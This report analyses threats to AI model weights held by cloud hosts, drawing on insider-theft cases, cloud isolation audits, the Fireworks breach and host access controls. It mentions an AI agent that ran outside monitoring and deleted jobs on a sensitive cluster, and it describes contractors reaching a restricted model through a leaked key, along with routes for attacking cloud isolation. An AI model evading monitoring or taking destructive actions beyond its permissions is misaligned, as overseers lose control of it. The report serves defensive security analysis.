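Each of those carries up to ten years in prison, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, and in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

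At the trial, Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Prosecutors answered with his pitches to investors, in which he claimed he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Stolen weights can be used without the years of work and great deal of money it takes to turn stolen designs into machines.

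### Nickolas Sharp at Ubiquiti

Unlike Ding, who left traces in his employer's logs, Nickolas Sharp tampered with the logs at his workplace. Sharp was a senior developer at a wireless equipment maker. Prosecutors never named the company, but SecurityWeek identifies it as Ubiquiti. He had credentials for its accounts at AWS and at GitHub, which stores program code.

In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, Sharp used his administrator access to download gigabytes of confidential data. He then changed how long the company kept its logs and renamed his session records to make colleagues appear responsible. This account comes from the US Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*.

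By January the company knew about the breach, and Sharp was on the team repairing the damage. During that work he anonymously demanded 50 bitcoin from his employer, then worth about $1.9 million, and when it refused he published some of the files. The FBI searched his home on 24 March 2021, about three months after the theft. A few days later he posed as a whistleblower and told a journalist that an unknown hacker had taken over the company's AWS accounts. The share price fell by about 20%, cutting the company's market value by more than $4 billion. Sharp pleaded guilty in February 2023 to damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. In May a judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay about $1.6 million in restitution.

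The company had given one person access to the data, the ability to change the record of who took it, and a place on the team that responded to the breach. AWS could hardly have stopped him, because he appeared in its systems as a customer's administrator with valid credentials.

Sharp's employer owned the accounts and could take whatever evidence remained to the FBI. A developer on a service like Bedrock is in a weaker position. The administrators work for the host, which also controls the logs, and the host's staff would be the first to investigate if something looked wrong. A careful host will keep logs out of reach of the people they record, but the developer has to trust that it has done so.

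### Coinbase's support agents

Unlike Sharp and Ding, the insiders at Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, were bribed. Coinbase (2025) told investors that criminals had paid "multiple contractors or employees" in support jobs outside the United States to collect customer records, using systems that the support staff needed for their work.

At least some of the agents did not work for Coinbase. TaskUs, a Texas company that supplies customer service staff, said it had identified two people who illegally accessed a client's information, and that the same campaign had affected other suppliers. In January 2025 it laid off 226 people who served Coinbase's customers from a centre in Indore, India. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) quotes a source as saying that TaskUs's workers in India earn $500 to $700 a month, which makes them cheap to bribe.

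The support agents took names, addresses, pictures of identity documents, account balances and transaction histories. Criminals then used the data to pose as Coinbase staff and talk customers into sending them money. Coinbase's access limits kept the agents from reaching passwords, private keys or customers' funds, but the records they could legitimately open were valuable enough to steal.

Over several months, Coinbase's monitoring caught individual agents opening records without a business reason, and the company dismissed them. But Coinbase concluded that these incidents were part of a single campaign only after the criminals emailed to demand money on 11 May 2025. Its lawyers' notice in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* (2025) dates the breach to 26 December 2024, four and a half months earlier. White recounts in her newsletter that in February an outside investigator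 had publicly warned that scammers were taking tens of millions of dollars a month from the exchange's users.

Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million ransom and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the attackers, according to its letter to customers. It estimated the cost of the attack at $180 million to $400 million, including repayments to customers. Other customers sued TaskUs for negligence, a claim TaskUs rejects. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

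A developer that knows its host well may still know nothing about the firms that supply the host's staff. Anthropic's requirement that partners guard against their own insiders would also have to cover those firms to stop this kind of attack. The comparison is limited, because a support agent must be able to read customers' records, while few people at a data centre need to read weights. But a current frontier model is worth far more than a list of cryptocurrency customers, so a thief could offer a much larger bribe to the few people who can read the weights.

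### Contractors with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it to only a limited number of companies, because it considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got access to it the same day. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, and backed this up with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an outside contractor.

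In its August risk report, Anthropic said that contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose staff write and grade training examples, had exploited a flaw in a platform for collecting those examples. The flaw gave them an API key, a kind of password that programs use to send requests to a model. The key gave access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. This appears to be the incident that Bloomberg had reported, since the month, the model and the involvement of a contractor all match.

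The access lasted roughly two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, or several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, then contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. It reported that the contractors had not reached weights or customers' data.

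The contractors misused the model but did not steal it, so closing the route left them with only the answers they had already received. If they had copied the weights, closing the route after 90 minutes would have made no difference.

The security of the vendors' platform and the limit on what a key from it could open were separate controls, and both had failed. The Next Web reported that Anthropic later admitted its February risk report had not considered these platforms. The same platforms also had a larger gap. From May 2025 until April 2026, about 50,000 people at vendors exchanged some 133 million messages and answers with Claude while the filters against biological weapons were off. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged. Because Anthropic had kept transcripts, it could search them later, and it found no evidence of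 worrying misuse.

### Capital One

In 2019, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, stole the data of about 106 million people that the American bank Capital One kept on Amazon's cloud. She got in from outside, through a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured. She had left Amazon in 2016 and used no access from her old job, so the theft was not a case of a cloud company's insider attacking a customer, though people often cite it as one.

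Thompson's experience at Amazon may have helped her to recognise Capital One's mistake, though plenty of people who never worked there would have recognised it too. For a developer that rents machines, this is an example of an outsider exploiting a customer's error, and it isn't evidence of whether a host's current staff would abuse their privileges. Capital One learned of the theft about four months later, when a stranger emailed to say that some of its data seemed to be posted online. A jury convicted Thompson in 2022.

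### What the lack of a case against a host can show

As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a major cloud host copying a customer's frontier weights, whether on its management's orders or through a rogue employee. This is some evidence in favor of the present arrangements, but its strength depends on how likely such a theft would have been to become public.

The known cases were discovered largely because of what the thieves did afterwards or because someone talked. Miqu Dev posted the files, Ding pitched to investors under his own name, and Sharp and the people behind the Coinbase bribes demanded money. Tips exposed the Mythos contractors and Thompson. Internal monitoring caught Ding's last upload and several of the Coinbase agents, but it didn't reveal the full extent of the activity in either case.

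A host that copied a rival's weights to study the design would have no reason to publish them, demand a ransom or show them to investors. It could study them in private, and anything it learned would look like ordinary progress in its own models. Someone on its staff might still talk, which becomes more likely as more people are involved in the theft. That risk is probably a developer's best protection against a theft ordered by the host's management, but it is weaker protection against two or three engineers who tell nobody.

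Copying a model also leaves every file in place and the model running as before, so the owner can't discover the theft by counting what is left, as they could with stolen money. Anthropic's August report also describes an AI agent that, while running outside the company's monitoring, deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, and they would have had nothing to notice if the agent had copied something instead. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

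A developer whose weights were stolen might not disclose the theft. Coinbase had to notify state officials and the customers whose personal data it had lost, but those notification laws cover personal information, which does not include model weights. Even in the public cases, some companies go unnamed. Prosecutors did not name Ubiquiti, and Mensch did not name his customer. A developer whose weights were taken from a host would also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, because it would still need that host's computers. However, Google cooperated with the prosecution of Ding, and Anthropic described its contractors' misuse of Mythos in some detail, although Bloomberg had already broken the story.

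How much a year without a publicly known theft should lower an estimate of the risk depends on how likely a theft was to be discovered. In November 2025, Habryka guessed that there was a 6% chance a host would think such a theft worth the risk within a year. Suppose, for illustration, that this meant a 6% chance of an actual theft. A year has passed and no theft has become public. If *p* is the original estimate and *d* is the chance that a theft would have become public by now, the revised estimate is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). The 6% estimate falls to about 0.6% if *d* is 90%, about 3% if *d* is 50%, and about 5.4% if *d* is 10%.

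Nobody knows the right value of *d*, and it varies by type of thief. For an enthusiast who wants to show off a model, it is close to 1. Users recognised Mistral's model within days, and today's leading models have far more users who would recognise them. The absence of a leaked Claude or GPT on public sites is therefore good evidence that staff at the big hosts have not leaked models the way an employee of Mistral's customer did. But that evidence covers only a few years. If leaks happened at random once a year on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in three years.

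If *d* is very low, as it could be for a host's management or an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, the clean record should barely change what a developer already believed. Nor is it a sign of hidden theft, because the record would also be clean if no thefts had happened. A developer has to judge these threats mainly by who can access the weights, what they would gain by taking them, and whether anyone outside the host would see the theft.

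## Isolation between customers at AI cloud providers

Theft by a host's own staff might never be discovered, but outsiders can test the barriers between a host's customers by renting a machine and checking what they can reach. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, tested 25 AI cloud companies this way between April and July 2026. At some, its testers could see other customers' data. At one, they could run programs inside a separate customer account they had opened for the test.

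Most of the 25 providers were neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out graphics processors for AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all rent from neoclouds.

### How hosts separate their customers

The lightest barrier between customers is the container, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. All the containers on a machine share the core of its operating system. A flaw in that core, or in the software that starts the containers, can let a program escape its container and may give it access to other customers' programs and files.

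A virtual machine has its own operating system and shares only the hypervisor and the hardware with other virtual machines on the same server. This gives a hostile program fewer openings than a container does, so escapes are rarer, though they do happen. A careful host puts each customer's containers inside a virtual machine, so an attacker has to break out of both.

A large model runs on many graphics processors at once, often in several machines, which exchange data over a fast internal network and load files from shared storage. The host must also separate customers on these networks, which it does through settings that control which machines can find one another. If a setting is wrong, one customer may be able to find or contact another's machines without anyone breaking in.

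The strongest ordinary form of isolation is to rent whole machines, known as bare metal, so that no other customer's programs run on them. Frontier developers do this, according to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, SemiAnalysis's report on its tests (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026). They also usually limit the operator to read-only access to their systems. But a developer that rents whole machines may still share the network, the storage and the host's management equipment with other customers, and another customer may have used the same machines a week earlier.

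Graphics processors make it harder to separate customers. Programs reach them through drivers and helper software that have high privileges on the machine, so a flaw in that software can break a container's isolation. Two customers on the same chip also share some of its circuits and, depending on how the host has divided it, some of its memory. Chip sharing matters less for the largest models, which fill whole machines and so don't share chips with other customers. For their developers, the shared network and management systems are the bigger concern.

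### Three earlier findings

*Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, a 2009 paper by Thomas Ristenpart and colleagues, was the first well-known study of isolation between cloud customers. It showed that a customer of Amazon's cloud could work out roughly where another customer's virtual machine was running and place their own on the same hardware. In some tests, this worked 40% of the time and cost a few dollars. The researchers could then observe how busy the other customer's machine was, but they did not read its files. Amazon said it had added safeguards against the method of locating a target. The researchers thought the surest remedy was to let customers pay for hardware they did not share.

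In 2021, the security company Wiz found a far more serious flaw in Cosmos DB, a database service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A data analysis feature exposed the keys to other customers' databases, which would have let Wiz read, change or delete the data of several thousand companies. Microsoft switched off the feature within two days of Wiz's report and told thousands of customers to replace their keys. It found no sign that anyone except the researchers had used the flaw.

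In 2025 Wiz found a flaw in the Nvidia software that lets containers use graphics processors. A hostile container could take full control of the machine it ran on. If containers are the only barrier between customers, this endangers every other customer on that machine. The flaw affected any host that ran a vulnerable version and accepted containers from strangers, as many AI clouds do. Nvidia released a fix, but each host had to install it. A year later SemiAnalysis still found the flaw at several providers.

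### The SemiAnalysis tests

SemiAnalysis ran the tests for the next edition of ClusterMAX, its ranking of AI clouds. The 25 providers gave it 32 clusters, or groups of connected machines, to test. In earlier editions it had mainly checked whether software was up to date, but this time it ran full security audits. It looked only for flaws and misconfigurations that were already public, some for more than three years. SemiAnalysis gave providers 90 days to fix what it found.

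The report describes several cases in detail:

| Weakness | What the testers could see or do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Customers shared machines and the software that managed them | See details of other customers; run programs in a second account of their own | Provider upgraded after several reminders over a few months |
| One access token for the monitoring system covered every customer | Read all customers' logs and performance figures | Provider fixed it within a week |
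| Wrong keys on the internal network | See 532 names and addresses of machines, including other customers' | Fixed |
| Wrong keys on a newly built cluster | See 80 machines from a rental of four | Provider corrected the settings before testing went on |
| The 2025 Nvidia flaw, at several providers | Escape from a container into the virtual machine around it | Fixed |

In the first case, each mistake was ordinary. The software was more than two years out of date, the host had not blocked traffic between customers, and some of its controls were reachable from the internet. Together, these mistakes gave the testers three possible ways into another customer's work. The testers demonstrated one in an afternoon, against an account the provider had set up for them.

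The provider had used vCluster, a product that gives each customer what looks like a separate cluster. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) accepts the finding and blames the provider for ignoring the company's instructions. The provider chose the "shared nodes" design, which gives each customer separate control software but still runs the customers' programs on the same machines. vCluster has a commercial interest in blaming the provider's setup, but Nanos and colleagues had also reported that the setup went against vCluster's documentation.

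Another customer on that cluster was a well-known company that runs open models for the public. An attacker there could have read its users' prompts and perhaps altered the answers. That is serious for the users, but the weights were of little interest because anyone can download an open model. If the company had been running a closed model, an attacker able to run programs in its account could probably have read the weights too.

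SemiAnalysis mostly saw information about customers: which machines they used, how busy those machines were, their project names, how full their storage was and how many requests their models received. The customers included banks, phone companies, universities and AI labs. The faulty monitoring system also covered a national intelligence agency from one of the world's ten largest economies. SemiAnalysis did not report that it could reach anyone's weights, but a thief could use the customer information to work out which machines are worth attacking.

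The container escapes show why a second barrier helps. At the providers where the testers escaped a container, they gained full control of the virtual machine it ran in, but did not try to get any further. If the container had been the only barrier, they would have controlled a machine that other customers used.

Some providers fixed the problems promptly. Others were slow, silent or openly hostile, so SemiAnalysis informed their customers and investors. One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword a sentence about a flaw it had found in 2025, because the wording could damage the brand. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence but corrected the month of the test. By the time it published the August report, every provider had either confirmed its fixes in writing or let SemiAnalysis check them.

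It is hard to judge from these tests how common such failures are. The report's title uses the word "most", but SemiAnalysis has not said publicly how many of the 25 providers failed, or how many exposed another customer's data. It did not name the companies in the worst cases, so nobody else can check those cases. The providers also knew who was testing them, so some test clusters may have been in better shape than those of paying customers. One provider said it had rushed to hand over its cluster before finishing the usual checks, which suggests that some were in worse shape.

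SemiAnalysis also profits from attention to the subject. It sells research, and the August report also previewed its ranking. Its November follow-up in *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) mixes warnings about a security crisis with promotion of its paid services. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its general claims. The individual findings are more credible because they rest on known flaws for which vendors had already published fixes, and because the providers later made changes.

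### When a customer reaches the management systems

It is worse for an attacker to reach the systems a host uses to manage its machines than to see another customer's data. A failure of isolation between two customers usually exposes only those who share a machine, network or service. The management systems may cover every machine in the building, and they work below or outside the barriers that separate customers.

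Most servers contain a small second computer, the baseboard management controller, that works even when the server is off. A technician can use it to restart the server remotely, install a new operating system or update the firmware. Preventing misuse depends on passwords and on the host keeping customers off the management network. A customer who gets past both has the same powers as a technician. Renting bare metal doesn't protect another customer from this attack, because the controller operates below any software that customer has installed.

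Nanos and colleagues list open management networks as one way they could see information about other customers, but they do not report using one to take control of another customer's machine. They also found at least one server whose network card was exposed to the customer renting the server. These cards are small computers that hosts often use to enforce the barriers between customers' networks. Nvidia's default setting treats the server's administrator as trusted, which makes sense when a company owns its servers. In a cloud that rents out bare metal, the administrator is the customer whose access the card is supposed to restrict. Nvidia offers a stricter setting that keeps the server's administrator out of the card.

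The card also poses a risk when a machine passes to a new customer. Reinstalling the server's software does not reinstall the card's, so a card that has been tampered with could stay in place for the next customer. A developer that moves its weights onto a used machine therefore depends on the host to have cleaned the card too.

On one cluster, a single key belonging to the provider gave full administrator access to every machine without a password. The provider confirmed that it had set up the cluster that way. This setup is convenient for repairs, but anyone who stole the key would have the same access.

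In the Cosmos DB case, too, the researchers reached more than customers' keys. Wiz later explained that its team had started as an ordinary customer and gained access to more than 100 of the service's internal management panels, which were meant for Microsoft's engineers.

Limits on what a host's staff can do also protect a developer against other customers. If engineers can read a machine's memory, so can a customer who breaks into the management systems. Hardware that shuts out the staff would also leave that intruder with much less access to exploit.

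### The Fireworks breach

Fireworks AI hosts open models for more than 10,000 customers and lets them train their own versions. In October 2026, intruders got into its systems twice, the second time through a cloud company that hosted some of its machines.

Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October. Someone had used its internal credentials to reach settings in a limited number of customer accounts, including keys and tokens that customers had stored there. In its first bulletin, the company said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets (David, *Fireworks AI Breach*, 2026). But on 9 November it announced that the intruders had also reached billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

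The breach affected only some weights. David describes them as incomplete model weights, and a Chinese report, 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, as the weights of unfinished models. A half-trained model can still be useful to a thief, but how useful depends on how far its training had got. Nothing public suggests that the intruders took a closed frontier model. The base models that Fireworks serves are open, so the weights worth stealing there are the versions that customers have trained on their own data.

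The second intrusion began on 23 October at the outside cloud company. The next day the intruders used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. None of these reports describes what access the intruders had at the cloud company, so it is unclear whether they used its management systems or found a password there. Either way, Fireworks' customers depended on the security of a company that many of them had probably never dealt with.

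Fireworks says it has found no effect on its main service for running models or on two other products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). It is still investigating and has not explained how the intruders first got its credentials. It blames the attack on a criminal group that steals access to AI models and resells it. Google's investigators have seen victims of this kind of theft incur more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. Such thieves want to run models at someone else's expense and have less use for the weights themselves, which may be one reason the reported loss of weights was small.

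A host may also hold credentials for its customers' data stores. Uber says an attacker used Fireworks' credentials to read drivers' licence details from storage that Uber had set up for its supplier, and that Uber's alerts did not go off. According to state filings so far, the theft affected nearly 7,900 people (Stan, 2026, *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*). The coding company Cursor says a key it had given Fireworks opened a store of records from its coding agents. Passwords in those records then helped an attacker place a tampered extension for Anthropic's Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Both companies trace their incidents to Fireworks, but no one has confirmed that they came from a single intrusion.

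Customers also had to revise their understanding of which data had been exposed. On 2 November Fireworks told the software company Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that the intruders might also have reached real customer data. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) confirms that the exposed data included chat transcripts and that the incident affected fewer than 1% of workspaces. By then Notion had already disconnected from Fireworks and deleted all its data there.

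The intruders took over credentials and machines belonging to the host, so they could reach many customers without breaching the barriers between them. None of this shows that one Fireworks customer gained access to another.

### Large clouds and smaller ones

The evidence favours the large clouds, though less clearly than their reputation might suggest. According to Nanos and colleagues, the top providers install security fixes with the same automated system they use to set up new clusters. Only a handful of the neoclouds they tested followed security bulletins automatically, and most of the rest updated on a fixed schedule, monthly or slower. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all publish terms for outsiders who report flaws, and Google and Microsoft pay more than $100,000 for the most serious ones. SemiAnalysis knew of only one neocloud, Together, that paid for such reports.

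Its published version checks are more mixed. In one comparison, Azure passed all four checks, while an unnamed provider near the bottom of the ranking failed all four. But Azure ran an Nvidia driver below the recommended minimum in an environment that SemiAnalysis tested. An outdated driver is a much smaller problem than a way into another customer's account. The checks also cover only what a customer can see from inside a rented machine, so they provide little evidence of how well either company protects its management systems.

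These results fit Anthropic's statement that the newer providers it relies on vary in maturity. But SemiAnalysis did not name the companies in its worst cases, so its findings can't show whether a particular host, such as Fluidstack or SpaceX, is weak. A developer that wants to know would have to run similar tests itself, ideally before sending its weights to the host.

A large cloud provider can hire better engineers and build more layers of defence, but it also runs services that thousands of companies share, and a mistake in one service can expose all its customers. The most far-reaching flaw described here was in Microsoft's Cosmos DB.

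## Shutting out and logging the cloud's own staff

Engineers at a cloud company sometimes need to access a customer's systems, for example to recover lost data or diagnose a fault. Amazon built its servers so that its engineers cannot log in to them. Google and Microsoft let engineers in for approved reasons, record the access, and offer customers a chance to refuse.

### Amazon's Nitro System

A conventional hypervisor gives its administrators full access to the server. The Nitro System, which AWS introduced in 2017 and now uses under all its modern virtual machines, has no administrator with that access. Separate AWS-designed cards handle networking, storage and management, leaving only a small hypervisor on the main processor. A security chip protects the firmware against unauthorised changes.

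AWS's engineers manage these servers through a fixed set of commands, such as starting or stopping a virtual machine. The system checks each engineer's authority and logs each command, as AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains. AWS promises that none of the commands can reach a customer's data and that even its most privileged engineers cannot bypass this restriction. The design makes repairs harder because engineers cannot examine an obscure fault on the customer's server and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate debugging hardware.

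If the promise holds, neither a rogue AWS engineer nor an intruder with the engineer's stolen credentials has an easy way to copy weights from a machine that a developer rents. There is also no access request that someone could approve by mistake. The design offers less protection against AWS as a company, which writes and signs the Nitro software and could in principle change how it behaves.

### What NCC Group checked

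In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of NCC's report, assesses seven claims by AWS. These include the claims that no employee can log in to the underlying server, that no management command can reach customers' content, that every use of these commands leaves a log entry, and that servers run only software that AWS has tested and signed. The reviewers concluded that the design fully supported all seven.

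| What NCC Group examined | What it left out |
|---|---|
| The management commands and who can use them | The hypervisor, the firmware and the software on the Nitro cards |
| How AWS develops, approves and installs Nitro software | The cards themselves |
| Whether engineers had any other way in | The data centres and their physical security |

The reviewers relied mainly on interviews with Nitro's engineers and on AWS's documents. They could read the internal documents on an AWS system but could not take copies. They ran no tests of their own and write that they cannot vouch for what AWS told them or confirm that the working system matches the design. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* quotes NCC's finding of no gaps "as a matter of design". The quotation is accurate but easy to overread, because a design review can find a back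 door in the plans but not one that exists only in the servers.

NCC also gives no assurance about later changes to the technology or to AWS's policy, whether AWS chooses them or is forced to make them. The review therefore gives little assurance to a developer worried about the host's management or a government order. Redford and Kuan add that accessing customers' data would run against AWS's business interests. That is true for most customers, but less convincing for a developer whose weights could help Amazon improve its own models.

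AWS has since done some of the checking that NCC did not. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a new part of the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. AWS has proved mathematically that this component's code keeps each virtual machine's data from unauthorised readers. So far the proofs cover starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and they assume that the hardware and the compiler, which turns the code into processor instructions, work correctly. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs. The engine runs on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's latest general-purpose processor, and Saidi's announcement does not mention AI chips.

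AWS also makes this promise in its standard contract, where the Nitro term commits it to having no technical means for its staff to read or copy a customer's content on these machines. In a slide, AWS (2026) calls the commitment "legally binding, not just technical documentation". In the same terms, AWS promises not to use customers' content to compete with their products, and customers waive any right of physical access to its servers. A customer could sue over a breach but would have trouble discovering one. A developer as large as Anthropic may have negotiated better terms, perhaps including a right to audit.

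### How Google asks and what it logs

Google's Access Transparency service, which is on by default, logs what Google's staff do with a customer's content. Its Access Approval service, which the customer has to turn on, requires staff to ask the customer before accessing that content.

Google engineers have no access to customer data by default. To get it, they need a suitable role, a trusted device, a physical security key and a valid reason, such as a support case. Google Cloud states as a principle that nobody can access customer data without another person's approval, but its list of conditions includes a colleague's approval only where the tools require it. Another Google Cloud document describes access by one person alone as "extremely difficult" rather than impossible.

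If the customer has turned on Access Approval, its chosen administrators get an email or an automated message when Google's staff request access. They can approve the request, refuse it, or approve it and later revoke the approval, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*. A cryptographic signature protects the request from tampering, and the customer can supply the signing key. If nobody answers, Google's staff get no access. An approval lasts until it expires or the reason for it ends, for example when the support case closes.

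The customer sees the log entry after the access happens. According to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, each entry gives the time, the resource, the type of action, the reason, and the engineer's job family, employer and country, but not their name. An entry marked as a data read means the engineer had permission to read the customer's data, not that they read it. Google's AI support agents also appear in these logs, under the job title "Support Agent" and without a country.

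The log also omits some access. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, Google does not log access by its standard automated software if several people have reviewed the code. This is reasonable because such software touches customers' data constantly, but hosts also use automated software to move weights between their sites, so a customer could not expect the log to show every copy. Requiring several reviewers protects well against one dishonest programmer but poorly against management, which employs all of them.

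Refusing access can also disrupt the customer's service. Google warned in its 2024 documentation that Access Approval may greatly slow its support and that its service guarantees do not cover the resulting disruption. It advised customers not to use Access Approval for projects that need high availability and a quick response, a description that fits a model serving millions of people.

### Microsoft's Customer Lockbox

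Microsoft's equivalent for its Azure cloud is Customer Lockbox. The process usually begins with a support ticket, but Microsoft can also start it after finding a problem itself. An engineer who cannot solve the problem with ordinary tools requests higher privileges from a system that grants them temporarily. The system checks how much access the engineer wants and how he logged in, and may also require a manager's approval.

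If the work requires direct access to customer data, Microsoft emails the customer's approvers, usually the owner of the affected account. They can read the original ticket before deciding. According to Microsoft, a request expires after four days without an answer, and an approved engineer gets access for a stated period.

The log entries that Microsoft lists for Lockbox on Azure record when someone created, approved or refused a request, or when it expired, but not what the engineer did after getting access. Lockbox for Microsoft 365, the company's office software, records the engineer's actions in the customer's audit log, according to ASD, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

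Both companies allow access without the customer's consent in some situations:

| Situation | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent outage | Can approve its own request automatically, but logs it | Need not ask through Lockbox |
| Urgent security or abuse investigation | Logs the access with its reason | Need not ask through Lockbox |
| Legal demand for data | Logs the access unless the law forbids telling the customer | Does not ask through Lockbox |

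Microsoft also makes an exception for engineers who see customer data by accident, for instance while recording network traffic to find a fault. Google turns off automatic approval for certain European and "sovereign" services, which shows it can run a cloud without that exception. Miller (2026), in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft*, recommends Lockbox for its audit trail but advises customers to protect their encryption keys first. Protecting the keys helps secure stored files but not weights in use.

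### AI chips and other companies' models

Nitro's protection extends to AI chips. AWS said in 2024 that its employees could not reach data that customers send to its Trainium and Inferentia chips or to several types of GPU machine (AWSInsider, 2024). AWS now describes the protection as inherent to every Nitro-based virtual machine.

Google's log covers TPUs, its own AI chips, and ordinary virtual machines with no listed limits, according to Google Cloud. Access Approval has fully supported TPUs since September 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Access Approval release notes*. Microsoft's Lockbox covers virtual machines, and by June 2026 it covered 42 Azure services, according to Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026).

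The protection is less clear when the host runs the model as a service. Nitro prevents the people who operate a server from accessing the data of the customer using it, but on Bedrock that customer is another part of AWS. Nitro cannot keep out whoever administers the AWS accounts that hold the models, so a developer has to rely on the separate restrictions AWS has built into Bedrock's software.

Google's AI platform, long known as Vertex AI, does not always log staff access to customers' data. Google Cloud lists several gaps, including custom-trained models that customers serve from their own containers, which is one way for a company to run a model it has built. Google Cloud says Access Approval does cover the platform's model registry, training service and prediction services.

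These services also protect the cloud's customer, which for a model like Claude is normally the company sending the prompts. For example, Microsoft lists OpenAI among the services Lockbox covers, which lets a bank that uses GPT on Azure approve access to the bank's data. This doesn't mean OpenAI gets a request when a Microsoft engineer needs to reach the weights. Google and Microsoft could give model developers an equivalent log for weights, and may do so privately, but their general documentation does not promise one.

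### Storm-0558

An intrusion at Microsoft in 2023 showed how much a customer's own logs can matter. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Services use these tokens to confirm that a user has already logged in. The intruders forged tokens with the key, and a flaw in Microsoft's checks let them use the forgeries to get into business and government email accounts too.

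The intruders got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel of officials and private experts that studied major incidents.

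The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023, about a month after it began, and told Microsoft the next day. The department's security staff had written their own alert, "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual entries in a log of access to individual emails. The department had this log only because it paid for a premium licence. The intruders used the same forged tokens against victims with cheaper licences, who had no such log to check.

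After criticism from the US government, Microsoft agreed in July 2023 to give more customers these logs at no extra charge. It also extended the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days.

Microsoft couldn't determine from its logs how the intruders got the key. In September 2023 it suggested that the key had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure, but said it no longer had logs from the period that could prove this. Six months later it corrected the account because it had never found a crash dump containing the key. The Board judged the intrusion preventable and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

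Customer Lockbox would not have stopped Storm-0558. The forged tokens made the intruders look like the customers' own users, so no Microsoft engineer had to request access. The State Department's log was useful because it recorded access to the emails themselves, no matter who opened them. A developer's equivalent would be a record of every program that opens the stored weights, including the host's own programs. Such a record still wouldn't show someone reading weights already in memory.

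### Digital escorts

Two years later, ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (2025) described a case in which Microsoft did have people supervising its engineers. The company used engineers in China and other countries to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. Because foreign engineers could not handle the department's sensitive data, Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered their commands into the systems.

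Many escorts knew far less about the systems than the engineers they supervised. Some were former soldiers with little programming experience who earned not much more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that the escorts trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious, "but we really can't tell". ProPublica did not report that anyone had used the arrangement to steal data.

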